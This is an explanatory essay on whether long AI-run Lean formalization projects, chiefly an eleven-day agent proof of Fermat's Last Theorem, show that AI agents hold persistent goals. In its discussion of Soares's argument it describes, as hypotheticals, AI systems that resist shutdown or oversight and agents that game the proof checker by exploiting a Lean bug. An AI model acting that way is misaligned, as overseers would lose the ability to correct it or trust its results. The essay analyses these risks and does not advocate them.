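# Multi-week AI formalization and proof projects as evidence of persistent goals

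## Formal proof, long-running AI agents, and what a persistent goal would be

Formalization means rewriting a mathematical statement and its proof in a language exact enough for a computer program to check every step. For a long time, mathematicians did this slowly and by hand. Thomas Hales began formalizing his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, in January 2003 and finished in August 2014, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. In 2025 and 2026, AI systems took over much of the labour, and projects grew from tens of thousands of lines of code to millions. The largest early case came in September 2026, when the AI company Anthropic published a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to the company, its model Claude wrote the proof in 11 days, "working largely autonomously", and proved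 29,500 intermediate theorems along the way.

Projects this long raise the older question of whether an AI system that stays on course for days does so because it has a lasting goal of its own. A project is coherent if its parts fit together and contribute to one result, but a system has a persistent goal only if it keeps choosing actions for the sake of some end, across interruptions, obstacles and changes of context. A finished proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is plainly coherent. It is much less clear whether any part of the system that produced it had a persistent goal, and how these systems work helps explain why.

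### Lean, its kernel and its library

All the main projects use Lean, a programming language and proof checker that the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich, in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, picks 17 plus 18 equals 35 as his example of a theorem that Lean will certify and nobody will find interesting. It has the merit of being short. In Lean one can first write the statement alone:

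```lean
theorem small_sum : 17 + 18 = 35 := by
  sorry
```

The part between the colon and the sign `:=` is the claim, and the proof follows the word `by`. Here there is no proof yet. The word `sorry` is a placeholder that lets the file compile, with a warning, so that other work can already refer to the theorem. A finished project contains no `sorry`. In this case one word finishes it:

```lean
theorem small_sum : 17 + 18 = 35 := by
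  rfl
```

The command `rfl`, short for reflexivity, has Lean compute both sides and check that they are equal. If the claimed value had been 36, Lean would have reported an error.

Lean processes a proof in two stages. A large, extensible component called the elaborator translates what a person or a model has typed into a minimal logical language. A small program called the kernel then checks the translation step by step, and a theorem counts as proved only if the kernel accepts it. A kernel bug could therefore let a faulty proof through, and Lean has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains the usual safeguard, which is to run the same proof through kernels that different people wrote in different programming languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another.

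New proofs in Lean can build on Mathlib, the language's main community library of mathematics, which holds thousands of definitions and theorems. Mathlib covers only a fraction of the published literature, so whoever writes a proof must also formalize anything it needs that Mathlib lacks. That is why the formal version of a 129-page paper by Andrew Wiles came to 13 million lines, more than five times the size of Mathlib.

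The kernel checks that a proof establishes its formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement matches the intended mathematics. If someone renamed the little theorem above "fermats_last_theorem", the kernel would still accept it. The match between a formal statement and the intended mathematics is called faithfulness, and it needs other checks. Unfaithful statements are not rare. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that judged only about 43% of a set of proved statements to be faithful.

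The fullest example of such checking followed the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released on 20 November 2026 after working on it with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long, and no one has read it through. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that volunteers confirmed four things within a day. The statement was the one already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted and Alpöge had not written. The code compiled for dozens of people. Two independent tools found that the theorem at the end of the code was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several independent checkers accepted the proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT logged his own run in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which records 175,187 modules compiled without error and no axioms beyond Lean's three standard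 ones.

The kernel checks only the finished file, so its result is the same whether the lemmas came from a single mind with a plan or from ten thousand disconnected guesses with the failures discarded.

### Blueprints and proof graphs

A large formalization begins with a blueprint, a plan that splits the proof into small statements and records which depend on which. These dependencies form a proof graph. Its root is the final theorem, and its leaves are statements that don't depend on anything still unproved.

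Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a theorem Hao Huang proved in 2019. In any set of more than half the 2ⁿ corners of an *n*-dimensional cube, some corner has at least √*n* neighbours that are also in the set. Huang's proof uses three lemmas. One describes a matrix with a row and a column for every corner, an entry of 1 or −1 wherever an edge joins two corners, and zeros elsewhere. Half of its eigenvalues are √*n* and the other half are −√*n*. Another, Cauchy's interlace theorem, limits how far eigenvalues can move when one deletes rows and the matching columns. At most 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 corners lie outside the set, so after deleting them from the matrix, the largest remaining eigenvalue is at least the original matrix's 2ⁿ⁻¹-th largest eigenvalue, which is √*n*. The third lemma states that some corner in the smaller graph has at least as many neighbours as the largest eigenvalue, which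 proves the theorem.

Prove2Me, the open platform that Chen and colleagues built for such work, lets an agent write the last step before anyone has proved the three lemmas. The agent's proof imports them as statements that still end in `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof. Each lemma becomes a separate task, and the platform marks the theorem as proved once all three have proofs. Someone working on Cauchy's theorem doesn't need to know that the file about cubes exists.

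People were working this way before AI agents did. Software engineers spent spare weekend hours on a blueprint for the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among larger numbers, working through its small goals one at a time. In June 2025, participants in a workshop at the Simons Foundation finished the remaining goals in five days, and Kontorovich, who had designed the blueprint, completed the last step. The result was entirely coherent, and a volunteer who proved one lemma and never came back still contributed to it. So a project can be coherent without every contributor holding its overall goal, though at least one person did hold it in this case.

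### Agents, harnesses and the limits of a context window

In the recent projects, the contributors are mostly AI agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as a file editor and the Lean compiler. It writes a proof, reads the compiler's errors, and tries again. The model can use only the text in its context window, which has a limited size measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). Text that drops out of the window is unavailable to the model unless something puts it back.

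If a context window holds a million tokens and a line of Lean takes ten, the window has room for 100,000 lines, less than 1% of the Fermat proof. The agents in that project produced about six billion tokens, enough to fill six thousand such windows, or about 460 tokens for every line in the final proof. A finished development of 25,000 lines would fit into one window, but at a similar ratio of tokens to lines, the attempts that led to it probably would not.

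Long runs therefore fail for reasons that have little to do with how hard the mathematics is. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists what goes wrong at scale: "statements drift, dependencies tangle, context decays, and local repairs corrupt distant work." In Anthropic's first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem, the agents similarly had some early success, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively.

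The remedy in both cases was a better harness, the software around the model that assigns work, stores records, runs checks and restarts agents. LeanMarathon gives separate agents the jobs of constructing, auditing, proving and repairing, and all of them work from one Lean file that serves as blueprint, proof skeleton and shared memory. In three autonomous runs, it formalized seven target theorems from two research papers, proving 258 lemmas and theorems. *LEAP* (2026) describes a related design in which the graph can hold several alternative routes to the same statement, and the statement is proved once every lemma on any one route is proved. Anthropic moved its agents to Prove2Me, where they consulted the graph of statements to decide what to attempt next.

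This makes it hard to infer goals from the result. The model's own memory does not span the project, so something else, usually a file, carries the final theorem from one session to the next.

### Why the question matters

Some AI safety researchers argue that a sufficiently capable system must plan toward outcomes. Hard results take many steps and involve many mistakes, so a system that reaches them reliably has to choose steps by their likely results and change course when an approach fails. On this view, doing that for weeks is already most of what it means to have a goal, so goals will arrive with capability whether or not anyone intends them. Others answer that a system can be capable without having lasting goals. It may excel at every task it is given and retain nothing afterwards, yet still produce large results if people or software keep setting tasks in a sensible order.

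The two sides expect different behaviour once circumstances change. A system with a persistent goal might keep pursuing it after its instructions changed, or treat oversight as another obstacle to plan around. A system that takes up each goal as it comes would stop when the tasks stopped. Multi-week proofs look like a good place to test the disagreement, because they are among the longest pieces of work that AI systems have completed and a checker determines whether they succeeded. They are also an unusual case, because the checker reports an error within minutes or hours, while in most long undertakings, such as a business or a research programme, a mistake can go unnoticed for months.

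### Four marks of a persistent goal

Four features distinguish a persistent goal from mere coherence. One is contribution, meaning that the system chooses its actions because they serve a single end. In the Fermat run, 29,500 of the 30,300 theorems that the agents proved, about 97%, went into the final proof. This is weaker evidence of contribution than it appears, because agents that take their next task from a graph of needed statements will waste little effort whatever they are aiming at, if anything.

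Another mark of a persistent goal is replanning after obstacles. Prove2Me's work on Huang's theorem includes a small, clear example. One agent built a proof on an auxiliary statement that a second agent then disproved. The first agent added the missing boundary condition and continued with a corrected version, which closed the whole branch. The agents did this replanning themselves. In the Fermat project, however, the largest change of plan was the move to Prove2Me after the early attempts had failed, and Anthropic describes that as something "we" did, meaning its staff.

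Recovery from distraction is harder to observe. Something, such as an interruption or an attractive side problem, must first pull the system away from its goal, and the system must then return without help. Researchers call the opposite "goal drift", in which a system gradually moves away from its original objective over a long run.

The last mark of a persistent goal is ownership, meaning that the system keeps the goal without being given it again at each step. A Prove2Me user can start an agent with the instruction to work on the next open milestone of a named mission. An agent that follows this instruction gets its goal from the user minutes before acting on it, and gets it again each time the instruction is repeated.

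When agents write things down, it is unclear whether their notes count as part of the system. A person who writes her plans in a diary still holds those goals herself. Similarly, a model that chose to record its aim and later chose to look it up would have some claim to hold that aim. The claim is much weaker if the harness pastes the objective into every new session, because a model with no lasting aim could then behave identically. Many real setups fall between these two cases, which is one reason people can disagree about the same run.

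A finished proof can show contribution and replanning at most, and only indirectly, because the file preserves the lemmas that worked but seldom the order in which anyone tried them or why the approach changed. It contains no evidence of recovery or ownership. Agents that never wandered off task may produce the same proof, line for line, as agents that wandered constantly until the harness restarted them.

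Evidence on recovery has to come from logs of the runs or from experiments that distract an agent. The natural way to test ownership is to stop restating the objective, remove the shared record, and see whether the agents still work toward the same theorem. One could also withdraw the objective midway and see whether the agents keep pursuing it.

### Three readings, and the projects they have to explain

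The long proof projects can be read in three ways. On the first reading, the AI systems hold the goal, pursuing the final theorem as their own end and steering by it. On the second, humans supplied both the goal and the plan by choosing the theorem, and often the proof to follow, and the agents carried out the plan. On the third, the proof graph and the proof checker produced the coherence, because the graph always lists what is still missing and the checker rejects whatever does not fit, so the parts combine whether or not any agent is aiming at the whole. Each reading can be partly true, to a degree that varies by project, and the projects differ a good deal.

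The earliest project in the table is by Gauss, an agent from the start-up Math, Inc., which formalized the strong form of the prime number theorem with what the company calls "targeted human scaffolding". Gauss then formalized two proofs about packing spheres in higher dimensions. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. recalls in Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work* that for dimension 24 "we only gave Gauss the paper, nothing else". By the autumn of 2026, individual mathematicians were also running large formalizations. *Autoformalization is now very easy* (Armstrong, 2026) reports that Armstrong and his collaborators formalized the Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem, a classic result on fluid flow, in two days. The start-up Axiom Math has formalized the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry of some 7,654 pages. An Axiom employee told Mehta,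 in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, that "the agents were finding tasks for themselves" within a loose hierarchy.

Two entries concern problems that had no previous proof. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, on whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal* reports that the work took about ten thousand agents under four days. The other entry concerns the Riemann Hypothesis. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026) gives a timeline of that work from 6 October to 16 November, which Alpöge says Claude compiled.

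| Project | System | Month | Duration | Lines of Lean | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prime number theorem | Gauss | 2025 | "a few weeks" | about 25,000 | Math, Inc. |
| Sphere packing, dimensions 8 and 24 | Gauss | after autumn 2025 | – | about 120,000 (dimension 24) | Scientific American |
| 500-page combinatorics textbook | 30,000 agents running Claude Opus 4.5 | April 2026 | 7 days | 130,000 | Chen and colleagues |
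| *Bandit Algorithms* (textbook) | 6 agents on Prove2Me | June–July 2026 | 13 days | 151,000 | Chen and colleagues |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | dozens of Claude agents on Prove2Me | September 2026 | 11 days | 13 million | Anthropic |
| Navier–Stokes, version with an outside force | about 10,000 OpenAI agents | September 2026 | under 4 days | – | e15 |
| Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem | Armstrong and collaborators, with AI | September–October 2026 | about 48 hours | 414,000 | Armstrong |
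| Stacks Project | Axiom Math's agents | November 2026 | – | about 16 million | Mehta |
| Riemann Hypothesis | Claude, with Alpöge | November 2026 | about 6 weeks | 17 million | Freedom Bunker, Lean community blog |

The columns are not directly comparable. The six weeks for the Riemann Hypothesis include finding the proof, while the 11 days for Fermat's Last Theorem cover translating a proof that mathematicians had accepted for three decades. A project's duration is also a poor guide to how long any one agent worked. The combinatorics textbook took 30,000 agents a week, so most of them can have done only a small part of it, whereas six agents spent 13 days on a book that came out slightly longer in Lean.

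Outsiders can check the line counts and proofs, and have done so. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads his own five-year project on Fermat's Last Theorem, reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, that he compiled Anthropic's code and confirmed its statement with a comparison tool. But the 11-day figure and the description "largely autonomously" come from Anthropic, and a judgement about goals would have to rely on those claims.

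## The view that long proof projects show persistent goals

### The argument from long tasks to wanting

People who think the Fermat agents were pursuing a goal can appeal to an argument made almost three years before the run. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, claimed that as AI systems got better at long tasks, they would look more and more as if they wanted things. He was replying to the common view that language models had turned out not to want very much, and that anyone who had predicted goal-driven AI should admit the mistake. Soares pointed out that the same models were also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects of a new kind or a series of novels with plenty of foreshadowing. He claimed that not wanting much and being bad at long tasks were more or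 less the same fact.

Soares says a system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many different starting points and despite many different obstacles. A strong chess program wants checkmate in this sense, since it gets there however its opponent moves. A blender does not want to blend apples. But if a blender spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, Soares thinks we might reasonably start to talk about its goals, without claiming anything about what goes on inside it.

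The argument runs as follows.

1. Long tasks take place in a world too large and surprising to plan for completely, so any plan will meet obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. A system that wandered off toward something else after each obstacle would miss the target it started with. A system that completes long tasks reliably must therefore keep finding new ways to the same target.
3. To keep finding new ways to the same target, whatever gets in the way, is to want it in the behaviourist sense.
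4. So a system that completes long tasks reliably wants things in the behaviourist sense.

Step 3 is a definition, which is why Soares calls the point "almost tautological". Only steps 1 and 2 could be false. He also treats wanting as a matter of degree, so the more a system's success depends on revising long plans, the more goal-directed it is.

He supports step 2 mostly with the example of humans. People want good meals and their friends' admiration, and they keep finding new ways to get them after the old ways fail, for instance after hunters have wiped out an animal they used to eat. There is also a little experimental evidence. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, a preliminary study, treats persistence and adaptability as abilities that come before success on long tasks, and tests them with small artificial exercises. Scores on one adaptability exercise,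 which draws on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs. But more capable models tend to do better on nearly every test, so the correlation might have appeared even if adaptability contributed nothing in particular. A software repair is also a much shorter job than anything in the table of proof projects.

Soares adds a second claim, for which he admits he has even less argument. The system has to pursue some target to do well, but that target need not be the one its developers trained it on or asked for. An alien watching early humans might have concluded that they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible. Then humans invented birth control, which showed that they had been after a jumble of other things that used to lead to descendants. This second claim makes the argument alarming, because a system that is good at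 getting past obstacles, and whose real target differs from the intended one, might treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky made the case again for general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with more emphasis on training. They argue that rewarding success on hard problems also strengthens the habits that lead to success, such as refusing to give up when an approach fails. Developers can therefore end up with a system that acts as if it wants things, even though they never asked for that.

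One reviewer, commenting under Soares's essay, accepted the first claim but did not share the alarm. The reviewer found the essay's main insight correct but far from new, and listed ways things might still go well. An AI system could want both to finish a long task and to act with integrity, and integrity could win when the two conflicted, as it does in many people. Alternatively, developers could shape the system's wants so that treachery never looked attractive, or keep people in the loop.

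### Eleven days in August 2026

The Fermat run looks like a good test of step 2, because it was long, it succeeded, and its developer published part of the agents' reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, it began in the early hours of 7 August 2026, when a small team at the company set a group of Claude agents to work on Prove2Me. The agents used a general-purpose internal research model, which Anthropic describes as roughly comparable to its Claude Fable 5.1. Dozens of them worked in parallel, writing statements, checking one another's statements and proving them. The team wrote one line of Lean, the statement of the final theorem, and occasionally commented on priorities.

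The proof follows the route that Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor took in the 1990s. Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ had a solution in positive whole numbers for some prime *p* of 5 or more. Then y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ) would describe a very strange elliptic curve, the Frey curve. Any two points on an elliptic curve can be added to get a third. Some points on the Frey curve give zero when *p* copies of them are added together, and the symmetries of the algebraic numbers shuffle these points around. Work by Barry Mazur implies that the symmetries map no smaller group of these points to itself, apart from zero alone. In technical terms, the curve's mod *p* representation is irreducible.

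Wiles's part of the argument shows that the curve is modular, meaning that a modular form, a highly symmetric kind of function, encodes the number of points on the curve modulo each prime. Every modular form has a level, a whole number that roughly measures its complexity. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet then implies that a related form of level 2 exists. No form of the required kind has level 2, so there cannot be a solution.

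| Day | What the agents finished |
|---|---|
| 1 (7 August) | Existence of the Taylor–Wiles primes, auxiliary primes that the modularity argument needs |
| 2 (8 August) | Mazur's theorem for points of order 19; Wiles's switch from the prime 3 to the prime 5 |
| 5 (11 August) | Irreducibility of the Frey curve's mod *p* representation |
| 8 (14 August) | The central step of Ribet's argument |
| 9 (15 August) | All sixteen steps of the Eichler–Shimura congruence that the proof needs, still waiting on one open result |
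| 11 (17 August), 11:05 am | The case of the Langlands–Tunnell theorem that the proof needs |
| 11 (17 August), 10:00 pm | Modularity lifting, Ribet's level lowering and Fermat's Last Theorem |

The table records when agents proved the last statement each theorem depended on. This differs from the order of the mathematical argument and shows little about when agents worked on what. Wiles's part, for example, begins with the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which the agents finished on the last morning. The final row lists three major results for the same minute because all three depended on the last open statement. When an agent proved it, the platform marked everything that depended on it as proved within seconds.

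The agents proved theorems faster as the run went on, passing 10,000 on Day 6 and reaching about 30,000 five days later. Over the whole run, they averaged about one theorem every half minute. The proofs of the 29,511 theorems that Anthropic checked contain about 533,000 smaller lemmas, and about 2.5 million of the 13 million lines are generated boilerplate. Six billion output tokens would cost $300,000 at Fable 5.1's list price, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, but Anthropic was not billed for using its own model.

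### Obstacles, estimates and abandoned routes

If the agents were working toward the final theorem, we would expect them to track how much work remained. They estimated how long parts of the proof would take and revised those estimates. On the morning of Day 5, their shared plan gave an estimate of one to three weeks for the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem. By mid-afternoon, the estimate was between days and a week. They finished the argument at about 9:40 that evening.

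Some time estimates also rose. Late on Day 4, Claude was checking a lemma that another agent had labelled as a few days' work, and noticed that its proof relied on Ribet's level lowering, which the project estimated would take months. Claude found a shortcut, but it worked only for the Frey curve, and the lemma was about a more general class of curves. On Day 10, an agent reported finishing in two hours and sixteen minutes a step that another agent had handed over with the label "weeks". It said the step went quickly mostly because a proof it had written earlier already contained the hard part in another form. The new proof ran to 7,300 lines and passed on the first attempt.

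The agents' time estimates were poor forecasts, but they are better evidence of steering because at least one affected what an agent did next. On Day 10, an agent judged that a statement about modular curves would take it a night, so it set the statement aside and substituted an algebraic version that could build on results the project already had. An agent that simply took the next item on a list would have had no reason to do that. However, the agent was choosing between two ways of proving the same small part, so its choice doesn't tell us whether it was taking account of the final theorem at all.

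The clearest case of an agent returning to its plan comes from 2:31 am on Day 9. Claude was working on a lemma about a finite group *H* acting on an annulus, a ring-shaped region. It had to show that the size of *H* divides a certain whole number *m* attached to any function that *H* leaves unchanged. After one idea failed, it considered the points on a circle where the function equals a suitable constant *C*. There are *m* such points, and *H* moves them around without leaving any fixed, so they split into sets with one point for each member of *H*. The size of *H* must therefore divide *m*. Claude called this "a beautiful route" and checked that it still worked when some of the points coincided. Then it noticed that the exact count of *m* points needed theory that the project had not yet formalized, and wrote, "Too heavy too. OK go with averaging plan."

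This resembles recovery from distraction, one of the marks of a persistent goal, because the agent considered an attractive idea and dropped it. But the idea was another way to prove the same lemma, so following it would have changed only the method. The episode also fits in a single passage of reasoning. Evidence of persistence across days would have to show the agent returning to something it had lost track of.

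Replanning after failure was common. On Day 3, another agent pointed out that Claude had wrongly assumed a bound on some denominators. Claude worked through an example, agreed, and abandoned its approach, but noted that the statement might still be true. On Day 5, it got stuck on a geometric classification problem and solved it by turning it into algebra. Soares's step 2 describes this behavior well, but it also describes what any competent mathematician does in an afternoon. A mathematician who finds a way around a difficulty in a lemma may have little interest in the paper the lemma is for.

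### False statements and a corrected review

A false statement does more damage than a hard one in a project like this, because no amount of work will prove it and every theorem that depends on it stays unproved. The agents therefore usually checked whether another agent's statement was true as written before anyone worked on it, and Anthropic says they caught several false ones early. At 10:10 am on Day 9, they found a false statement and corrected it, and by 12:54 pm the whole branch that depended on it had been proved.

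The checks could also fail. On the last morning, an agent reported that a lemma it had approved as a reviewer was false. Another agent had found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had only reasoned about. Nobody had yet tried to prove the lemma.

The most striking correction came at 8:25 that evening, about an hour and a half before the end, when another agent objected to a lemma that Claude had approved. Claude rechecked its argument and found the mistake. It had reasoned that if two maps agree after their outputs are multiplied by a number *r*, the maps themselves must agree. The same reasoning fails on a clock, where doubling 1 o'clock and doubling 7 o'clock both give 2 o'clock. Points on the curves and surfaces in the proof behave in the same way, so the two maps could differ by a shift that becomes zero when multiplied by *r*. Claude's note ends: "Own-miss. I must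 post a correction promptly".

The agent's correction of a review it had already finished is a good sign of contribution, because its own task was over and the only reason to reopen the review was the state of the wider project. However, the agent made the correction only after another agent objected, and a well-trained model might admit an error in any setting, including one where it had no stake in the result.

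A related passage makes the case harder to interpret. Less than three hours before, while writing statements for its own work, Claude had started to make the same kind of error, cancelling a multiplication on the wrong side, and had caught it unaided. If one agent wrote both passages, it recognised the error in the afternoon but then overlooked it in a review it had already filed. If two agents wrote them, they did not share the lesson. Anthropic replaced the agents' working names before publishing, so readers cannot tell which.

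### The last hour

On two evenings, the agents wrote openly about goals. When the last part of Mazur's theorem closed on Day 5, three of them saw the result within 25 seconds of one another. One called it "the milestone the whole day was about", and another wrote that it was what "tonight aimed at". At 10:02 pm on Day 11, with Fermat's Last Theorem marked as proved, an agent wrote: "This is the campaign's goal: e2e FLT on prove2me." (The abbreviation "e2e" means end to end.)

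These remarks are the most direct evidence that agents had the larger objective in view, but they are easy to overrate. A temporary worker can tell a visitor the company's goal for the quarter, and may even be pleased when the company meets it, without having any such goal once the contract ends. The agent attributed the goal to the campaign. One of the few human instructions in the run, quoted in Anthropic's announcement, was to push for Mazur's theorem "to be done soon". Anthropic doesn't date the instruction, but the evening's target may well have come from a person.

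When one agent saw that nothing beneath the final theorem was still open, it began querying the platform every ten seconds. Another wrote that it would check independently before posting anything. A third, which had older data, was surprised to find the last step closed and told itself not to jump to conclusions. One agent noticed only at 10:19 pm, 19 minutes after the event, and resolved to double-check what it called a momentous claim before reporting it.

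A few minutes later, someone excitedly asked in the team's chat whether the whole theorem was now formalized. An agent replied that Prove2Me checks each statement separately and that nobody had yet rechecked the whole proof. It wrote that until someone did, the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

By 10:01 pm the mark beside the final theorem read "Proved", but the agents still did a recheck. A system whose only goal was to change the mark would have had nothing left to do. The agents instead treated the mark as evidence about whether the theorem had a correct proof, which supports the view that their goal was the mathematics itself. This also fits the reviewer's suggestion that an AI system can be eager to finish and honest at the same time. But the recheck was already part of the plan, since one of the agents called it the project's "acceptance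 test", and the caution about colleagues could be a habit that training instils in every kind of conversation.

Parts of the system detected its success at different times by checking a web service, some of them twenty minutes late. This would also be odd if a single entity had been pursuing one goal for eleven days.

### How the proof was verified

Prove2Me compiles each proof against the bare statements it relies on, so the platform's mark did not rule out errors between theorems, such as two that each assume the other. On the morning after the run, the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems from source outside the platform, and a day later it built them as a single Lean project. The build fails if any `sorry` remains or if the final theorem rests on any axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. It also derives Mathlib's own version of Fermat's Last Theorem from the project's version, so the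 agents could not have made the theorem easier by defining a term in a convenient way.

The team then checked the proof with two tools it had not written. Lean's *Comparator*, which its developers describe as a "trustworthy judge for Lean proofs", compared the theorem with a reference file that relies on Mathlib alone. It also replayed the whole proof through Lean's kernel from scratch. The second tool, nanoda, is a separate version of the kernel written in Rust. The team sped it up with small published patches that did not change its logical rules, and nanoda accepted every declaration.

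Kevin Buzzard did the important outside check. Compiling the code took him nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib, on a machine with 96 cores. In his post on Xena, he notes that the new argument covers only prime exponents of 17 and above. An earlier project had already formalized the theorem for the odd regular primes, for which Ernst Kummer proved it in the nineteenth century. These include all the odd primes below 17, since the smallest irregular prime is 37. He adds that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" about mathematics from the work, because it faithfully follows the early literature on the proof. In his view, it does show how much autoformalization can now do.

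Buzzard also looked for cheating. An agent whose only goal was to pass the kernel's check might exploit a bug in Lean. The Next Web reports that he had an agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. He read the flagged lines, about 100 in all, and found that they set up a harmless shortcut for writing proofs. He thinks it extremely unlikely that a hack completed the proof, since the code visibly builds the mathematics that the proof requires.

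Five days after Anthropic's announcement, the security firm Trail of Bits published a short fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean accepted. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces it to a bug in all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1, including those the Fermat project used. The bug was in native evaluation, a feature that runs compiled code and trusts the answer; Lean's kernel was sound. A proof that uses native evaluation normally carries an extra axiom, which the Fermat project's build would have rejected.

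The absence of a hack is some evidence about the agents' goals. Soares's second claim is that a system that seems to pursue a proof might really be pursuing the checker's approval, and these goals would lead to different behavior only where the checker has a hole. The Fermat agents produced half a million lemmas of real mathematics while some kind of hole existed, which counts against the simplest version of the worry. This evidence is weaker than it might be, because the agents knew that a stricter recheck was coming and there is no sign that any of them knew about the bug.

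### What the published excerpts leave out

Almost all the evidence about the agents' behaviour comes from about forty excerpts in a document that Anthropic wrote about its own product. Anthropic says Claude chose most of them, picking important moments and points where its reaction was particularly notable. The excerpts make up far less than one part in a hundred thousand of the run's six billion tokens. A test of persistence needs episodes in which an agent forgot the theorem for an hour or spent a night on something useless, and this selection would be unlikely to include them. Anthropic does not claim that the selection is representative, and says it has not independently verified the mathematics in the passages.

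Removing the agents' names makes the document even weaker evidence about persistent goals. Persistence is a fact about one system over time, and a reader can't link two passages to the same agent unless the text reveals the connection. The Day 10 report about a proof from the previous Friday is a rare exception, and even there the agent might have found the old proof by searching the platform. Anthropic also removed the agents' notes from the Lean files at release because the notes mixed mathematics with bookkeeping, though the bookkeeping would probably be the most useful part for studying goals.

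The code gives some evidence that was not hand-picked. About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude to compare the proof with Buzzard's project. Claude estimated that about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat, word for word, a statement in another proof file, and that one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. A single planner who could see the whole proof would be unlikely to prove the same lemma 300 times. Some of this is due to the platform, which handles each theorem in isolation and so makes copying easier than sharing. But the repetition still suggests that each agent was focused on its own theorem, whatever it knew about the rest of the proof.

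### Whose wanting, and in what sense

Defenders of the argument have an answer to many of these doubts. Soares says explicitly that he makes no claim about an AI system's internal states, so it doesn't matter whether the agent that wrote "the campaign's goal" meant it, or whether it felt any pleasure about Mazur's theorem. It also doesn't matter that the objective came from Anthropic. An assistant that wants whatever it is instructed to want still wants it, in the behaviourist sense, for as long as it keeps working around obstacles to get it. On this definition, the argument isn't undermined if the logs merely report an assignment.

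That is a fair reply, and it disposes of the objection about inner states. It leaves two other difficulties, which concern behaviour.

One question is which system the behaviour belongs to. The system that kept working on Fermat's Last Theorem for eleven days combined dozens of agents, a harness, a shared plan, a platform with the theorem at the top of its list, and a few people who commented on priorities. As a whole, it fits Soares's description quite well, but so does a construction company, whose workers can help finish a cathedral without thinking past the end of the day as long as a manager plans ahead. If the steering is spread across the system like this, people can redirect it by changing the plan or the theorem at the top of the list, and there is much less reason to fear that it would resist. Changing the plan might not be enough if the steering is in the model.

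The other difficulty is that one success is not enough to meet the definition, which requires the same outcome from many starting points and against many kinds of obstacle. Anthropic's earlier attempts had the same target theorem but did not use Prove2Me, and they broke down when the agents lost track of the project, so the outcome depended heavily on the starting point. The obstacles were also all mathematical, and they arose along a route that mathematicians had mapped out thirty years earlier. Step 1 of the argument, which describes a large and surprising world, is therefore only partly true of this case. False statements and missing theory did surprise the agents, but nobody in Anthropic's account took away their instructions, offered them a different theorem, or told them to stop partway through.

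## The view that humans supplied the goal and the plan

In the Fermat run, Anthropic's staff chose the theorem, and mathematicians had worked out how to prove it using elliptic curves by the mid-1990s. People who favour the second reading of the long proof projects think these choices were the goal-directed part of the work, and that the agents did a great many short jobs.

This view rests on the difference between planning a proof and filling it in. Splitting a long proof into steps requires keeping the final theorem in mind, because each step must help prove it, while proving a single step requires only its statement and a list of facts to use. If people did the splitting, the agents could have finished every step without holding any goal for longer than a step takes. Even if Soares is right that a system that reliably completes long tasks must want the outcome, the system that completed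 the long task would then include the people who planned it, and the model on its own would have completed only short ones.

Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, describes ordinary human collaborations in much the same way. He told the Simons Foundation that the mathematician is almost like "a program manager who sets the architecture of the project", while people around the world fill the holes.

Whether people split up the work varies by project. The record is unusually good for the strong prime number theorem, which Gauss formalized in 2025, because Math, Inc. staff answered other Lean users' questions in public.

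### Four jobs in a formalization

Kontorovich (2025), in *The Shape of Math To Come*, divides formalization into four jobs. A Decomposer breaks the mathematics into small steps in ordinary language. A Translator writes each step as a Lean statement, with `sorry` where the proof should go. A Solver tries to replace each `sorry` with a proof. A Conductor looks at what failed and decides whether to split a step further, translate it again or search the library for an existing result.

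His worked example is the proof that √2 is irrational. The textbook version supposes that √2 = *m*/*n*, where *m* and *n* are not both even. Squaring gives *m*² = 2*n*², so *m*² is even, and therefore *m* is even. Then 4 divides *m*², so *n*² and *n* are also even, a contradiction. A Lean proof must fill the gaps in this argument, such as why a number is even whenever its square is. Claude, acting as Decomposer, split the argument into eleven lemmas and wrote them in Lean. A Solver proved them all with some help from Kontorovich, and the result was 140 lines long.

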